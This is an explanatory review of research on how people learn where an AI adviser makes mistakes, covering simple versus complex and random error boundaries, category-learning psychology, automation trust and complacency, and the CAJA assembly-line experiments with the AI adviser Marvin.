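# Simple, complex and random AI failures: how easily people learn where an AI errs

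## What an error boundary is, and what makes one simple or random

In AI-advised decision making, a computer system recommends an action and a person, such as a doctor, judge or loan officer, decides whether to follow it. No system is right every time, so it helps the person to know which cases it gets wrong as well as how many. Whether the person can learn this depends partly on whether the mistakes follow a simple or complicated rule, and on whether they occur every time the rule applies or only sometimes. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) called the simplicity of the rule parsimony and the irregularity of the mistakes stochasticity. In their experiments, online workers did better with an AI whose errors were simple and consistent.

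### The cycle of advice

The person and the AI work through a series of cases. For each input x, the AI suggests an action h(x), which may be wrong, and the person accepts or overrides it. The environment then returns a reward that depends on her choice, the best action (hidden from her until then) and the resources used, such as her time. The team's performance is the sum of the rewards from all cases. These rewards are also the only feedback she can use to learn where the AI is reliable.

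The 2019 paper's example is hospital readmission. When a patient is about to go home, a classifier (a program that sorts cases into classes) predicts whether he will be back within 30 days. The doctor then decides whether to enrol him in a follow-up programme, which makes a return less likely but costs money. In *Data-Driven Decisions for Reducing Readmissions for Heart Failure*, Bayati, Braverman and colleagues (2014) built a real classifier of this type from the records of a hospital in Washington, DC, where a readmission cost $13,679 on average. If the programme costs $1,300 and prevents 35% of returns, enrolling a patient saves money only when his risk of returning is above about 27% ($1,300 divided by 35% of $13,679). Enrolling everyone would lose money, so the doctor has to choose which patients to enrol.

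### The error boundary and the mental model

The error boundary is a function, f: (x, h(x)) → {T, F}, that takes an input and the AI's output and returns T if the output is the correct action and F otherwise. It differs from the AI's decision boundary. The readmission classifier's decision boundary separates the patients it predicts will return from those it predicts will stay well, while its error boundary separates the patients it gets right from those it gets wrong. One can be far more complicated than the other. Bayati and colleagues' classifier uses 253 variables, so no doctor could reproduce its predictions in her head, but the mistakes of such a classifier could still fall on one group of patients that she could describe in a few words.

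Her mental model, m: x′ → {T, F}, is her belief about where the AI makes mistakes. For each input, it records whether she trusts the AI. The input x′ contains only the features available to her, which may differ from the AI's. For example, a doctor may know that a patient skips his tablets, which the electronic record doesn't show, while the classifier may use trends in laboratory results that she hasn't looked at. A richer mental model could give a probability instead of a yes or no, or could take account of the AI's stated confidence.

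The function m can disagree with f in two ways. The doctor may accept wrong advice and send home a patient whom the classifier wrongly called safe, who then comes back. Or she may override right advice, which wastes her time and may lead her to a worse decision than the one the classifier recommended. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) shows how updating a classifier can cause the first error without the doctor noticing. In its example, a doctor works for a year with a classifier that is 95% accurate and learns that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a version that is 98% accurate but errs on the elderly. Because her mental model hasn't changed, she now accepts wrong advice about the patients for whom she trusts the classifier most.

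### Parsimony

Suppose the classifier gives wrong advice on young patients with low blood pressure and right advice on everyone else. The failure rule is "age = young and blood pressure = low". A feature paired with a value is a literal, and literals joined by "and" form a conjunction, so this rule is one conjunction of two literals. If the classifier instead fails on old patients with high blood pressure and young patients with low blood pressure, the rule is "(old and high) or (young and low)", which has two conjunctions of two literals each. A rule written as conjunctions joined by "or" is in disjunctive normal form. Bansal and colleagues measure the complexity of an error boundary by counting its conjunctions and literals. A boundary with fewer of them is more parsimonious.

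An extra conjunction makes the rule harder to use as well as longer. Under the short rule, a doctor who knows only that a patient is old can accept the advice. Under the longer one, if the four combinations of age and blood pressure are equally common, she can't predict an error from age or blood pressure alone, so she has to check both for every patient. An extra literal also makes the rule longer, but "young and low blood pressure and diabetic" covers fewer patients, so the AI errs less often.

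The number of literals in a rule also depends on the vocabulary used to state it. A doctor who habitually asks whether blood pressure is in line with age could state the two-part rule as a single literal. The 2019 paper acknowledges that a real error boundary may belong to any class of function. It uses rules written with "and" and "or" because they let the experimenters raise the complexity in controlled steps, and because any other form would have needed further assumptions about how people represent rules.

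Dimensionality is the number of features that describe each input and that the user can see. It is a property of the task rather than of the errors, and it determines how many possible rules she has to choose among. Three yes-or-no features allow 12 possible conjunctions of two literals, and ten allow 180. A doctor who could see all 253 of the heart-failure classifier's yes-or-no variables would have more than 127,000 to consider.

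### Stochasticity

So far the AI has failed every time the rule applied and never otherwise. Two probabilities describe how far it departs from this pattern. Bansal and colleagues also use the letter f for the failure rule itself, the formula that picks out the inputs where the AI tends to err. P(err|f) is the chance of an error on an input that fits the formula, and P(err|¬f) is the chance on an input that does not. When the errors are perfectly regular, these are 1 and 0.

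Suppose the classifier is now right about one in ten of the young patients with low blood pressure, and still right about everyone else. P(err|f) falls to 0.9 and P(err|¬f) stays at 0. This is one-sided noise, meaning that the AI sometimes succeeds where the rule predicts failure but never fails elsewhere. With two-sided noise, it can also fail where the rule predicts success. The two-sided condition in the 2019 experiments had P(err|f) = 0.85 and P(err|¬f) = 0.15. The chance that the AI is wrong about a patient in each of the four groups is as follows.

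| Patient | One conjunction, no noise | Two conjunctions, no noise | One conjunction, one-sided noise | One conjunction, two-sided noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low pressure | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.85 |
| Young, high pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Old, low pressure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Old, high pressure | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.15 |

Under one-sided noise, every error the doctor sees involves a patient who fits the rule, so only the AI's occasional success on such a patient can mislead her. Under two-sided noise, the AI also makes errors on patients who don't fit the rule. If a fifth of her patients are young with low blood pressure, then out of 100 patients she can expect 17 errors among those who fit the rule and 12 among the rest, so about four in ten errors can mislead her about which patients the AI tends to get wrong.

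### Where the randomness comes from

Bansal and colleagues give three reasons why a real AI's errors might look like those in the right-hand columns of the table. One is that designers want the AI to generalise to new patients. A learning algorithm that fitted its decision boundary to every patient in the training records would be memorising chance details of those records, so designers prefer a smoother boundary and accept errors on some of the cases close to it. Near the boundary, the AI is right about some patients and wrong about others, and no short rule separates the two groups. A simpler model can therefore have a more stochastic error boundary.

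Another reason is that the AI may use features that the user can't see. Suppose the classifier errs on every patient whose haemoglobin fell during the hospital stay, and on nobody else. That rule has one literal and no randomness. But the doctor's screen shows only age and blood pressure. If haemoglobin fell in 85% of the young patients with low blood pressure and in 15% of each other group, her experience of this AI will match the last column of the table exactly. The AI will usually be wrong about the first group and occasionally wrong about the others, and studying age and blood pressure more closely won't tell her which patients it will get wrong.

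Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the general point with two classes of data points that overlap along a single feature. Within the overlap, that feature gives only a probability of each class, but adding a second feature separates them. They call uncertainty aleatoric when it comes from chance that no further information would remove, and epistemic when it comes from lack of knowledge. They conclude that the same uncertainty can count as either, depending on which features are used. Adding features also makes a model harder to fit and requires more data. The doctor would face a similar trade-off. If her screen showed the haemoglobin trend, the errors would become perfectly regular, but she would have one more feature to search through before she noticed the pattern.

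The person can also know something that the AI lacks as input, which can make its errors easier for her to predict. If the patient record doesn't show who skips their tablets, the classifier may repeatedly fail on those patients. A doctor who knows who they are will find a simple rule in these failures, which look random to a developer who has only the record. The software behind the 2019 experiments didn't allow for this case, because its AI always had every feature the user had, and possibly more.

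The remaining source is chance in the outcome itself. In *Leveraging nonlinear relationships and interactions*, Mortensen, Atuegwu and Sacco (2026) tried to predict which pneumonia patients would return to a Connecticut hospital within 30 days. They point out that some patients come back because of a fall or an accident. No one could have predicted that from the pneumonia. Their three models reached an AUC of 0.62 to 0.64. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who returned than to one who did not; guessing gives 0.5.) At the cut-off that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, about one in six of the patients flagged as high-risk returned.

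Other readmission models do little better. Al Wahaibi, Al Jaadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine*, got 0.645 at best in Oman and cite reviews that put such models between 0.60 and 0.70 whatever the algorithm. They blame factors missing from hospital records, such as medication adherence and caregiver availability. The doctor's 95% accurate classifier is thus an idealisation, though a poor model can also have high accuracy. Only 9.9% of the Connecticut patients returned, so a program that predicted "no return" for everybody would have been right about 90% of the time. It would have been wrong about the patients who did return, and nobody knows how to identify them in advance.

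### Why equal accuracy can be worth different amounts

In the 2019 experiments, a participant gained 4 cents for accepting right advice, lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice, and got nothing for overriding. With these payoffs, two AIs that are both 80% accurate can earn a user different amounts. Suppose one errs on all young patients with low blood pressure, who make up a fifth of the total, and on no one else, while the other errs on a random fifth of patients. A user who knows where the first AI errs accepts its advice on the other 80 patients in every hundred and earns $3.20. With the second AI, accepting everything gains $3.20 and loses $3.20, and overriding everything earns nothing. Because she can't tell which advice is wrong, any mixture of the two also averages zero.

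One-sided and two-sided noise affect these sums differently. The one-sided noise in the table raises the AI's accuracy to 82%, but a user who knows the rule still earns $3.20 at best, because a one-in-ten chance of being right doesn't justify risking a 16-cent loss. One-sided noise can, however, make the rule take longer to learn. Two-sided noise also lowers the most she can earn. Even with perfect knowledge of the rule, she would accept 68 right recommendations and 12 wrong ones in every hundred patients, and earn 80 cents.

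Something close to the equal-accuracy case occurs in hospital models. Mortensen and colleagues' three models had almost the same AUC, yet they flagged different people. Among the patients each model put in its top tenth for risk, 7.6% had kidney disease for the logistic regression, 26.1% for a method based on decision trees, and 40.6% for a neural network. When one model flags a patient and another doesn't, one of them must be wrong about him, so the models err on different people. A doctor who had learned where one model errs would have to start again with another.

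Giving up some of the AI's accuracy may even help its user. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) models a user who accepts advice only when the AI's stated confidence reaches a − λ/(1 + β), where a is her accuracy when she solves the case herself, λ is the points she loses for that effort, and β is the penalty for a wrong decision. If she is always right, loses half a point for the effort and loses one point for a mistake, the threshold is 0.75. She ignores the AI below that threshold, so a training method can sacrifice accuracy there to produce more right answers that she will use. On an artificial data set built to show the effect, a linear classifier trained this way dropped from 86% to 69% accuracy while the team's average payoff rose from 0.593 to 0.654. On all four real data sets the realised payoff fell, even though the payoff expected from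 the AI's own confidence scores mostly rose. These results show that the trade can help, but give little reason to think that it usually does. The model also assumes a perfectly rational user who has a confidence score from the start and takes it at face value, whereas a doctor with a new classifier has to learn from her own cases when to believe it.

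## Before 2019: how people learn rules and live with faulty automation

Learning where an AI errs is a case of learning a category. A doctor using an AI classifier, for example, has to sort her patients into those it gets wrong and those it gets right, and she finds out which group a patient was in only after she has acted. Psychologists studied how people learn categories for decades, mostly using simple shapes, before anyone asked the question about AI advice. Their work partly explains why some failure rules are harder to learn than others. Other researchers watched people supervise automatic machinery that sometimes failed, and found that people can get worse at catching a machine's mistakes when its reliability never changes.

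### Six ways to divide eight objects

In *Learning and Memorization of Classifications*, Shepard, Hovland and Jenkins (1961) used eight objects that varied in three two-valued features, such as large or small, black or white, and triangle or square. Participants had to learn which four objects belonged in each of two groups. There are 70 ways to choose four objects from eight, but many have the same structure with the features swapped, such as "all the black ones" and "all the large ones". Treating those as the same type leaves six types, and the table has one example of each.

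| Object | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | A |
| Small black triangle | A | A | A | A | A | B |
| Large black square | A | B | A | A | A | B |
| Small black square | A | B | B | B | B | A |
| Large white triangle | B | B | B | A | B | B |
| Small white triangle | B | B | A | B | B | A |
| Large white square | B | A | B | B | B | A |
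| Small white square | B | A | B | B | A | B |

Type I depends on colour alone. In type II, group A contains the black triangles and the white squares, so size is irrelevant and neither colour nor shape helps on its own. In types III, IV and V, the rule "black means A" is right for six of the eight objects, and the learner has to remember two exceptions, one black and one white. In type VI, changing any single feature moves an object to the other group, so knowing only two of its features doesn't help. Participants found type I easiest, followed by type II, then types III, IV and V, which were about equally hard, and finally type VI.

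If group A holds the inputs that an AI gets wrong, each type is a possible error boundary. The rule "(old and high blood pressure) or (young and low blood pressure)" is a type II boundary for a doctor who sees those two features and one irrelevant one. People master type II sooner than type IV, but someone who is still learning can predict errors better under type IV. A user who has noticed only that the AI tends to fail on black objects can predict six of the eight outcomes in type IV, while a user who has noticed only colour or only shape in type II does no better than chance.

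The order also depends on people being able to attend to the features one at a time, as they can with shape and size. When the features blend together in perception, as the brightness and saturation of a colour do, people find type II harder than types III, IV and V. For a radiologist trying to see what an AI's misread scans have in common, the features may be more like brightness and saturation than like shape and size.

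### Boolean complexity

The order of difficulty had no simple explanation until Feldman (2000), in *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning*, proposed that a category's difficulty is proportional to its Boolean complexity, the number of literals in the shortest formula that defines it. "(Black and triangle) or (black and square)" has four literals, but it picks out the same objects as "black", so its complexity is 1. "(Black and triangle) or (white and square)" has no shorter equivalent, so its complexity is 4. For types I to VI, Feldman gave complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10, which match the order of difficulty.

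He then tested the idea beyond these six with 41 types of category, covering every structure with three or four features and two to four members. The objects were drawings of amoebas whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. Participants saw all the amoebas on one screen for 10 to 20 seconds, with the members of a "species" in the upper half and the rest below. They then sorted the same amoebas one at a time. Across 215 participants, accuracy fell as Boolean complexity rose.

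People also did better when the smaller group was the one named as the species. Most categories came in two versions, one with the smaller group as the species and one with the larger. This factor and complexity together explained about half of the variation in accuracy. Within the six families of categories (each with a fixed number of features and members), complexity explained between 37% and 98% of the variation.

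The match for the original six types isn't exact, because two of Feldman's formulas aren't the shortest possible. Type III in the table can be written as "(black and large) or (triangle and small)", which has four literals, as many as type II. Type IV can be written as "(black and (triangle or large)) or (triangle and large)", which has five. The complexities then become 1, 4, 4, 5, 6 and 10, and formula length no longer explains why people learn type II before type III. One possible reason is that type II involves two features and type III involves all three. Feldman did say he shortened the formulas with rules of thumb, because finding the shortest one is computationally intractable in general. The downward trend across the 41 types doesn't depend on these two cases, but they weaken the claim that literals are the right thing to count.

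### Counting literals and counting conjunctions

The 2019 experiments described failure rules by how many conjunctions and literals they had in disjunctive normal form. That form doesn't allow the kind of shortening that Feldman used, so the same rules can rank differently under the two approaches.

| Failure rule | Conjunctions | Literals as written | Boolean complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| young and low pressure | 1 | 2 | 2 |
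| young or low pressure | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| young and low pressure and diabetic | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| (young and low pressure) or (young and diabetic) | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| (young and low pressure) or (old and high pressure) | 2 | 4 | 4 |

The rule "young and low pressure and diabetic" is simpler than "young or low pressure" if you count conjunctions, but more complex if you count literals. The last two rules are equal on both counts as written, but the first of them can be shortened to "young and (low pressure or diabetic)", while the other can't be shortened. Only the rule that shortens lets a doctor accept the advice on every old patient without checking anything else.

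The counts also differ when we describe the same boundary by the classifier's successes instead of its failures. If the classifier fails on patients who are young and have low pressure, it succeeds on those who are old or have high pressure. Negating a formula swaps "and" with "or" but adds no literals, so the failures and successes always have the same Boolean complexity. In this example, however, the number of conjunctions rises from one to two.

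Early experiments had found that people learn "and" categories more easily than "or" categories, which seems to favour counting conjunctions. Feldman instead attributed the difference to the size of the named group. With two features, "and" picks out one of the four combinations and "or" picks out three, and people learn more easily when the smaller group is the one named. If the same holds for AI errors, then telling users which cases the AI gets wrong should work better than telling them which it gets right, as long as the errors are the minority. This is an inference from experiments in which people classified amoebas, and several differences could matter for a doctor. She meets patients one at a time over months, has no screen showing every type of patient with the correct label, and makes decisions that affect what feedback she gets.

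Chater's commentary, *The logic of human learning* (2000), called the result important within the restricted domain of Boolean concepts and asked how far it would generalise. One gap is that the species never had exceptions. An amoeba with a given set of features always belonged to a species or never did, whereas a patient with a given age and blood pressure may get right advice one month and wrong advice the next.

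### Learning when the feedback is unreliable

One way to measure the complexity of an irregular category is to count its exceptions as part of its description. Under the principle of minimum description length, a learner looks for the shortest combination of a rule and a list of the cases that break it. "Errs on young patients with low pressure, except these two" is a good description if the rule covers twenty patients. If there are eight exceptions, the rule shortens the description very little. In *Categorization Under Complexity*, Fass and Feldman (2002) tested a wide range of categories defined on two dimensions, from regular to highly irregular, and found that description length accounted well for how well people learned them. On this view, a complex failure rule and random errors make an AI hard to learn for the same reason, since both lengthen the description of its errors.

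But a list of exceptions is useful only if the same cases come back. For a new patient, the doctor needs to know the odds. Psychologists study how people learn such odds, or probabilistic category learning, with the weather prediction task. On each trial, the participant sees one or more of four cards with different geometric shapes, guesses whether they mean rain or sunshine, and then sees the answer. Each card makes one kind of weather more likely, but no card or combination determines the weather, so even someone who knew all the odds would often be wrong. People learn to predict better than chance, often by relying on one card or on their memory of the simplest displays.

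A person watching an AI can therefore pick up a tendency in its errors without ever finding a rule that fits all of them, but any single case is weak evidence. Suppose the doctor is choosing between two theories that seem equally likely, that the classifier errs on young patients with low pressure and that it errs on old patients with high pressure. If the errors are perfectly regular, one young patient with low pressure is enough to show which theory is right. Under the two-sided noise of the 2019 experiments, where the chance of an error is 0.85 for patients who fit the rule and 0.15 for everyone else, an error on that patient makes the first theory only 85% likely. A second error on a similar patient raises this to 97%. If the classifier is instead right about the second patient, the two theories are equally likely again.

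People who know the odds don't always use them well. Suppose a lamp lights up at random, on the left 70% of the time and on the right 30%. Someone who always guesses left will be right 70% of the time. Many people instead guess left on about 70% of trials, a pattern called probability matching, and are right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

The same habit would be expensive for a user of AI advice. If a fifth of patients fit the failure rule, a doctor who knows it perfectly can earn 80 cents per hundred patients in the 2019 game under the two-sided noise above. If she matches, she accepts 15% of the advice on patients who fit the rule and 85% on the rest. She loses 39 cents on advice she wrongly accepts and 12 cents on advice she needlessly overrides, leaving her with 29 cents. Under one-sided noise, with a 0.9 chance of error for patients who fit the rule, matching lowers her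 earnings only from $3.20 to $2.92. Both mistakes cost the same in the lamp experiment, so a 16-cent penalty for one of them might make people more careful than this calculation assumes.

One explanation for matching is that people are still looking for a pattern that would let them be right every time, which means sometimes guessing the rarer outcome. This search is wasted effort with a random lamp, but it might succeed with an AI, because errors that look random on the doctor's screen may follow a feature she can't see there. She has no easy way to tell whether to keep looking or settle for the best rule she has.

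### Three things that can be constant

People who supervise automatic machinery also have to choose between relying on it and stepping in, and researchers have varied how constant its faults are. "Constant" can mean three things here. An AI's errors can be regular across inputs, so that a rule about the inputs identifies them. Its reliability can be steady over time, so that it gets the same share of cases right each week. Or its errors can be constant in size, like those of a bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

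These properties can vary independently. Suppose a classifier fails on every young patient with low blood pressure and on no one else. If such patients make up a tenth of admissions in summer and three tenths in winter, its accuracy falls from 90% to 70%, although the failure rule hasn't changed. Another classifier might fail on a random fifth of patients all year round. Its accuracy is a steady 80%, but its failures have no pattern for the doctor to learn. Error size doesn't apply to either classifier, because yes-or-no advice is either right or wrong.

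### Errors of constant and variable size

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention*, studied errors of magnitude. Participants ran a simulated milk pasteurising plant and could control a pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. The pump delivered exactly the requested flow, or missed it by a constant or variable error. The flow-rate display could likewise be exact or have a constant or variable error, which gave nine versions of the plant.

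In principle, a constant error is easier to live with than a random one. If a pump always delivers 10% more than the operator requests, she can request 91 litres to get 100. She can't correct for a random error this way. Trust tended to grow with experience when the pump was exact or had a constant error, but not when the error varied. Still, any sign of a fault reduced trust significantly, even when the error was constant or had no effect on the plant's output.

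Participants used the automation when they trusted it and worked by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it. When they distrusted one function of an automatic component, they also trusted another function of that component less, but the distrust didn't spread to separate components. The spread of distrust within a component could be a problem for an AI that fails in one narrow, well-defined area. A classifier looks like a single component to its user, so a doctor who catches it failing on young patients might begin to override its good advice on old ones.

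The findings on constant and variable errors are hard to interpret, and later attempts to repeat the experiment have made them less certain. Long, Lee and colleagues (2022) returned to the pasteuriser in *Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* after their own earlier replication had failed to reproduce the original account of how trust develops. In that replication, with twelve Japanese students, trust rose with experience when the pump's error varied, the opposite of the original finding. The students also scored higher with the variable error than with the constant one (95.1 against 90.8), probably because the variable error was smaller. Its standard deviation was only 2%, while the constant error was 10% of the requested flow. Few firm conclusions can rest on twelve people, especially as the analysis left out three whose plants had crashed, but any experiment on whether regular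 errors are easier to handle has to keep the amount of error the same.

### Steady reliability and complacency

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), forty people took part in four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. They steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant percentage of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the percentage switched between low and high every ten minutes.

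After about 20 minutes, participants whose routine had constant reliability were much worse at noticing what it had missed. Parasuraman and colleagues called this complacency. In a second experiment, monitoring was the participants' only task, and they caught the failures very efficiently whether or not the routine's reliability changed. So complacency arose when people had other work to do and could leave one job to the machine. Follow-up experiments found the same pattern with experienced pilots and with rarer failures.

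This result doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that consistent AI errors help the user, because the experiment varied the percentage of malfunctions the routine caught, not whether a rule could describe the ones it missed. A routine that catches a steady 80% might miss a random fifth of all malfunctions, or it might miss every fault in one gauge. In the second case, a pilot who knew about that gauge could watch it and safely ignore the others.

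A user who has learned a simple failure rule may become complacent. Once she knows that the classifier fails only on young patients with low blood pressure, it makes sense for her to stop checking its advice on the others. She will then be slow to notice if an update moves the errors to another group. An experiment is unlikely to reveal this problem if judging the AI's advice is the participant's only task, since people with no other task kept watching the automation.

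### Reliability that depends on the situation

*Effects of training operators on situation-specific automation reliability* (Masalonis, 2003) is the closest of these automation studies to the question of error boundaries. In a real-time simulation, air traffic controllers used an automated tool to help them find aircraft on conflicting paths. The tool was very reliable in normal traffic but less reliable in "Free Flight" scenarios, in which certain aircraft departed from their flight plans. In the terms used for the classifier, this pattern is a failure rule with a single literal and some noise. A controller who knew only the tool's average reliability would trust it too much in Free Flight and too little the rest of the time.

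Masalonis considered training as a possible remedy for this kind of misplaced trust. Training can teach operators the rule for when the automation fails, so they don't have to discover it from their own mistakes, but someone must already have worked out the rule. Participants in the 2019 experiments weren't told the rule and had to work out when the AI failed from the money they won and lost.

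## The 2019 experiments on simple and complex failure rules

Bansal and colleagues ran their experiments on CAJA, an open-source web game set on an assembly line. Objects come down the line one at a time, and the player has to label each one "defective" or "not defective". An AI adviser called Marvin recommends a label. The player can accept it or press a "compute" button, which always supplies the correct label. After each decision, she learns how much money she has won or lost.

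The player in CAJA can see some of an object's features, such as its shape, colour and size, but not its contents. Marvin, the AI, has access to all the features. The software generates the labels at random, so studying the objects won't teach her which ones are defective, and no player starts with more expertise than another. The only useful thing she can learn is when Marvin fails. A study of real doctors would have mixed up how well they knew medicine with how well they knew the classifier.

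Marvin's failures follow a rule. If the rule is "blue and square", Marvin mislabels every blue square and labels everything else correctly.

### The payoffs and the 0.8 threshold

As before, the player earns 4 cents for accepting right advice, loses 16 cents for accepting wrong advice and gets nothing for computing. Computing stands for doing the work herself, which she does perfectly, but she forgoes the 4 cents she could have earned by accepting good advice. Bansal and colleagues made the loss four times the gain to imitate high-stakes work, where a wrong decision does far more harm than a right one does good.

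If the chance that Marvin is right about an object is p, accepting earns an average of 4p − 16(1 − p) cents, or 20p − 16. This is positive only when p is above 0.8, so a player who thinks Marvin has more than a one-in-five chance of being wrong should compute.

In a companion experiment on updates, which used the same game and payoffs, Marvin started with an accuracy of 80%. That was the break-even point, so a player's score depended on how well she could tell Marvin's right advice from wrong.

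### How players learned

Bansal and colleagues hired 25 workers for each version of the game through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Workers earned an average of $20 an hour. In each round, the researchers measured simple regret, the difference between a worker's reward and what a player who knew the rule would have earned. Average regret fell as the game went on. *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (Bansal, 2021), a doctoral dissertation that reprints the study, reports that regret converged to zero for most workers.

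When Marvin is right 80% of the time, always accepting gives an average regret of 3.2 cents a round (16 cents in a fifth of the rounds), and so does always computing (4 cents in four fifths of them). Workers who only became bolder or more cautious would have stayed at that level, so a fall towards zero means they had learned something about which objects Marvin gets wrong. In the companion experiment, players with better mental models scored higher, and those with wrong or unsure ones scored lowest.

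The researchers traced one worker's choices through 100 rounds. She could see three features, and Marvin failed on small circles of either colour. After accepting wrong advice about a small red circle early on, she began to compute on small red circles, and then on red circles in general. She accepted wrong advice about small blue circles three times before she began to compute on them too. She then made one more mistake on a small red circle. From then on, she computed on all small circles and accepted the advice on everything else. Most of her wrong decisions came in the first 45 rounds.

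The researchers inferred these stages from her clicks, which could also fit other beliefs. Once she was computing on both small red circles and small blue circles, she might have learned the general rule, "small circles", which covers both with less to remember, or she might have been remembering two separate kinds of object. Her last slip suggests that she was remembering them separately and forgot one.

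A mental model can be partly correct in two ways. An over-fitted model misses some of the AI's failures, as "small red circles" did. An over-generalised model includes cases where the AI is right, as "all small objects" would. A person can also make both mistakes at once by generalising too early on the wrong feature. "Red circles", for example, leaves out the small blue circles and includes the large red ones.

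These mistakes reduce a player's earnings by different amounts. Suppose that Marvin is 80% accurate, that small red circles and small blue circles each come up in 10 of every 100 rounds, and that the six other kinds of object come up equally often in the remaining 80. The table shows a player's average earnings over 100 rounds if she acted on each belief.

| Where she thinks Marvin fails | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice overridden | Earnings |
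|---|---|---|---|
| Small circles (the true rule) | 0 | 0 | $3.20 |
| All small objects | 0 | 27 | $2.13 |
| Small red circles | 10 | 0 | $1.60 |
| Red circles | 10 | 13 | $1.07 |
| Nowhere | 20 | 0 | $0 |
| Everywhere | 0 | 80 | $0 |

On these assumptions, the worker's move from "small red circles" to "red circles" made her worse off, although it took her closer to a rule with the right number of literals. An over-generalised belief costs less than an over-fitted one, but it may last longer. When a player accepts wrong advice, she loses 16 cents and knows at once that her model has a gap. When she computes, she gets nothing whether Marvin was right or wrong, so she can't learn from her earnings that she turned down good advice. To find out from her earnings, she would have to accept advice she distrusts.

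### One conjunction or two

To test parsimony, Bansal and colleagues compared a rule with one conjunction of two literals, such as "red and square", with a rule made of two such conjunctions, such as "(red and square) or (small and circle)". Some features may be more noticeable than others, so they gave different workers different versions of the same rule, such as "red and square" or "blue and circle". They also varied the number of visible features. The dissertation's charts cover two to seven features and show scores from the last 50 rounds of the game. Workers scored higher when Marvin's failure rule had only one conjunction.

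One reason may be the number of possible rules. With n visible two-valued features, a player can pick k of them in C(n,k) ways and give them values in 2^k ways, so there are C(n,k) × 2^k conjunctions of k literals. For two literals, this gives the earlier figure of 12 with three features (3 × 4) and 40 with five (10 × 4). A rule with two conjunctions is a pair of these, so there are up to 66 pairs with three features and 780 with five. Some pairs reduce to a shorter rule or cover the same objects as another pair, but there are still many more rules to consider than with a single conjunction.

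A player can learn one half of the rule without the other. If Marvin is 80% accurate and fails equally often on red squares and on small circles, a player who has noticed only the red squares earns $1.60 per hundred rounds, half of what she would earn if she knew the full rule. A middle-range average score in this condition could therefore mean that most players knew half the rule, or that half of them knew all of it and the rest knew none of it.

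Scores from the last 50 rounds are also a poor measure of how quickly workers learned the rule. In a game of 100 rounds, a worker who found the rule in round 10 and one who found it in round 45 could get the same score. The lower scores with two conjunctions mean either that workers knew the rule less well in the second half of the game, or that knowing it helped them less. Knowing the rule helps less if Marvin gives good advice less often, so the interpretation of the result depends on whether Marvin was equally accurate under both rules.

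### Whether accuracy was the same

Bansal and colleagues conclude that systems with "exactly the same accuracy" can lead to different team performance, depending partly on how simple their failure rules are. But they don't state Marvin's accuracy in each condition, and changing the rule could have changed it. If every combination of features is equally common, "red and square" covers a quarter of the objects, while "(red and square) or (small and circle)" covers half, because no object can fit both parts. By contrast, each feature added to a single "and" rule halves the number of errors. The table shows what players could expect to earn in 50 rounds.

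| Failure rule | Marvin's accuracy | Knows the rule perfectly | Accepts everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two conjunctions of two literals | 50% | $1.00 | −$3.00 |
| One conjunction of two literals | 75% | $1.50 | −$0.50 |
| One conjunction of three literals | 87.5% | $1.75 | $0.75 |
| One conjunction of four literals | 93.8% | $1.88 | $1.38 |
| One conjunction of five literals | 96.9% | $1.94 | $1.69 |
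| One conjunction of six literals | 98.4% | $1.97 | $1.84 |

If the experiment had worked like this, the scores would be a poor measure of learning. Even a player who knew the rule perfectly would earn a third less with two conjunctions than with one. With six literals, a player who had learned nothing and accepted everything would earn $1.84, more than a player who knew the rule perfectly could earn with two.

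The researchers probably did hold the AI's accuracy fixed. CAJA sets the AI's performance separately from the complexity of its failure rule, so they could have done this by making the objects it fails on more or less common. The companion experiment on updates used this method. As Bansal and colleagues describe it, Marvin was 80% accurate with a two-literal rule, which would have made it 75% accurate if all objects were equally common. After an update, Marvin was 85% accurate for all three groups of players, although one group kept the same rule and the other two got three-literal rules.

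The score axis in the dissertation's chart for two to six literals stops at $1.50, which also suggests that the AI's accuracy was fixed at 80%. At that accuracy, workers could expect to earn at most $1.60 in 50 rounds, whatever the rule. If every kind of object had instead been equally common, workers facing a six-literal rule could have averaged $1.84 without learning anything. The chart doesn't settle the question, because workers who computed too often could also have earned less than $1.84, but a fixed 80% seems more likely.

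On that reading, the parsimony result does reflect how well workers knew where Marvin failed, but it doesn't show that the length of the rule made the failures harder to learn. In 100 rounds with one conjunction, a player would meet about 20 failures, all of them red squares. With two conjunctions, she would meet about 10 red squares and 10 small circles, so she would have half as many examples for learning each part of the rule. An experimenter could separate the effect of a longer rule from the effect of fewer examples by giving players of the two-conjunction game twice as many rounds before counting their scores.

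*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) tests more directly whether accuracy is enough, and reports that a more accurate AI can make the team worse. According to the shorter workshop paper, players had 150 rounds, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% at round 75. For some players, the failure rule stayed the same. For others, it gained a condition, for example from "blue and square" to "small and blue and square", so Marvin made no errors on objects it had previously got right. A third group got a new rule that caused errors on such objects. These players scored lower after the update than players whose Marvin had stayed at 80%, because they had to learn the failures again. Scores rose when the update introduced no new errors.

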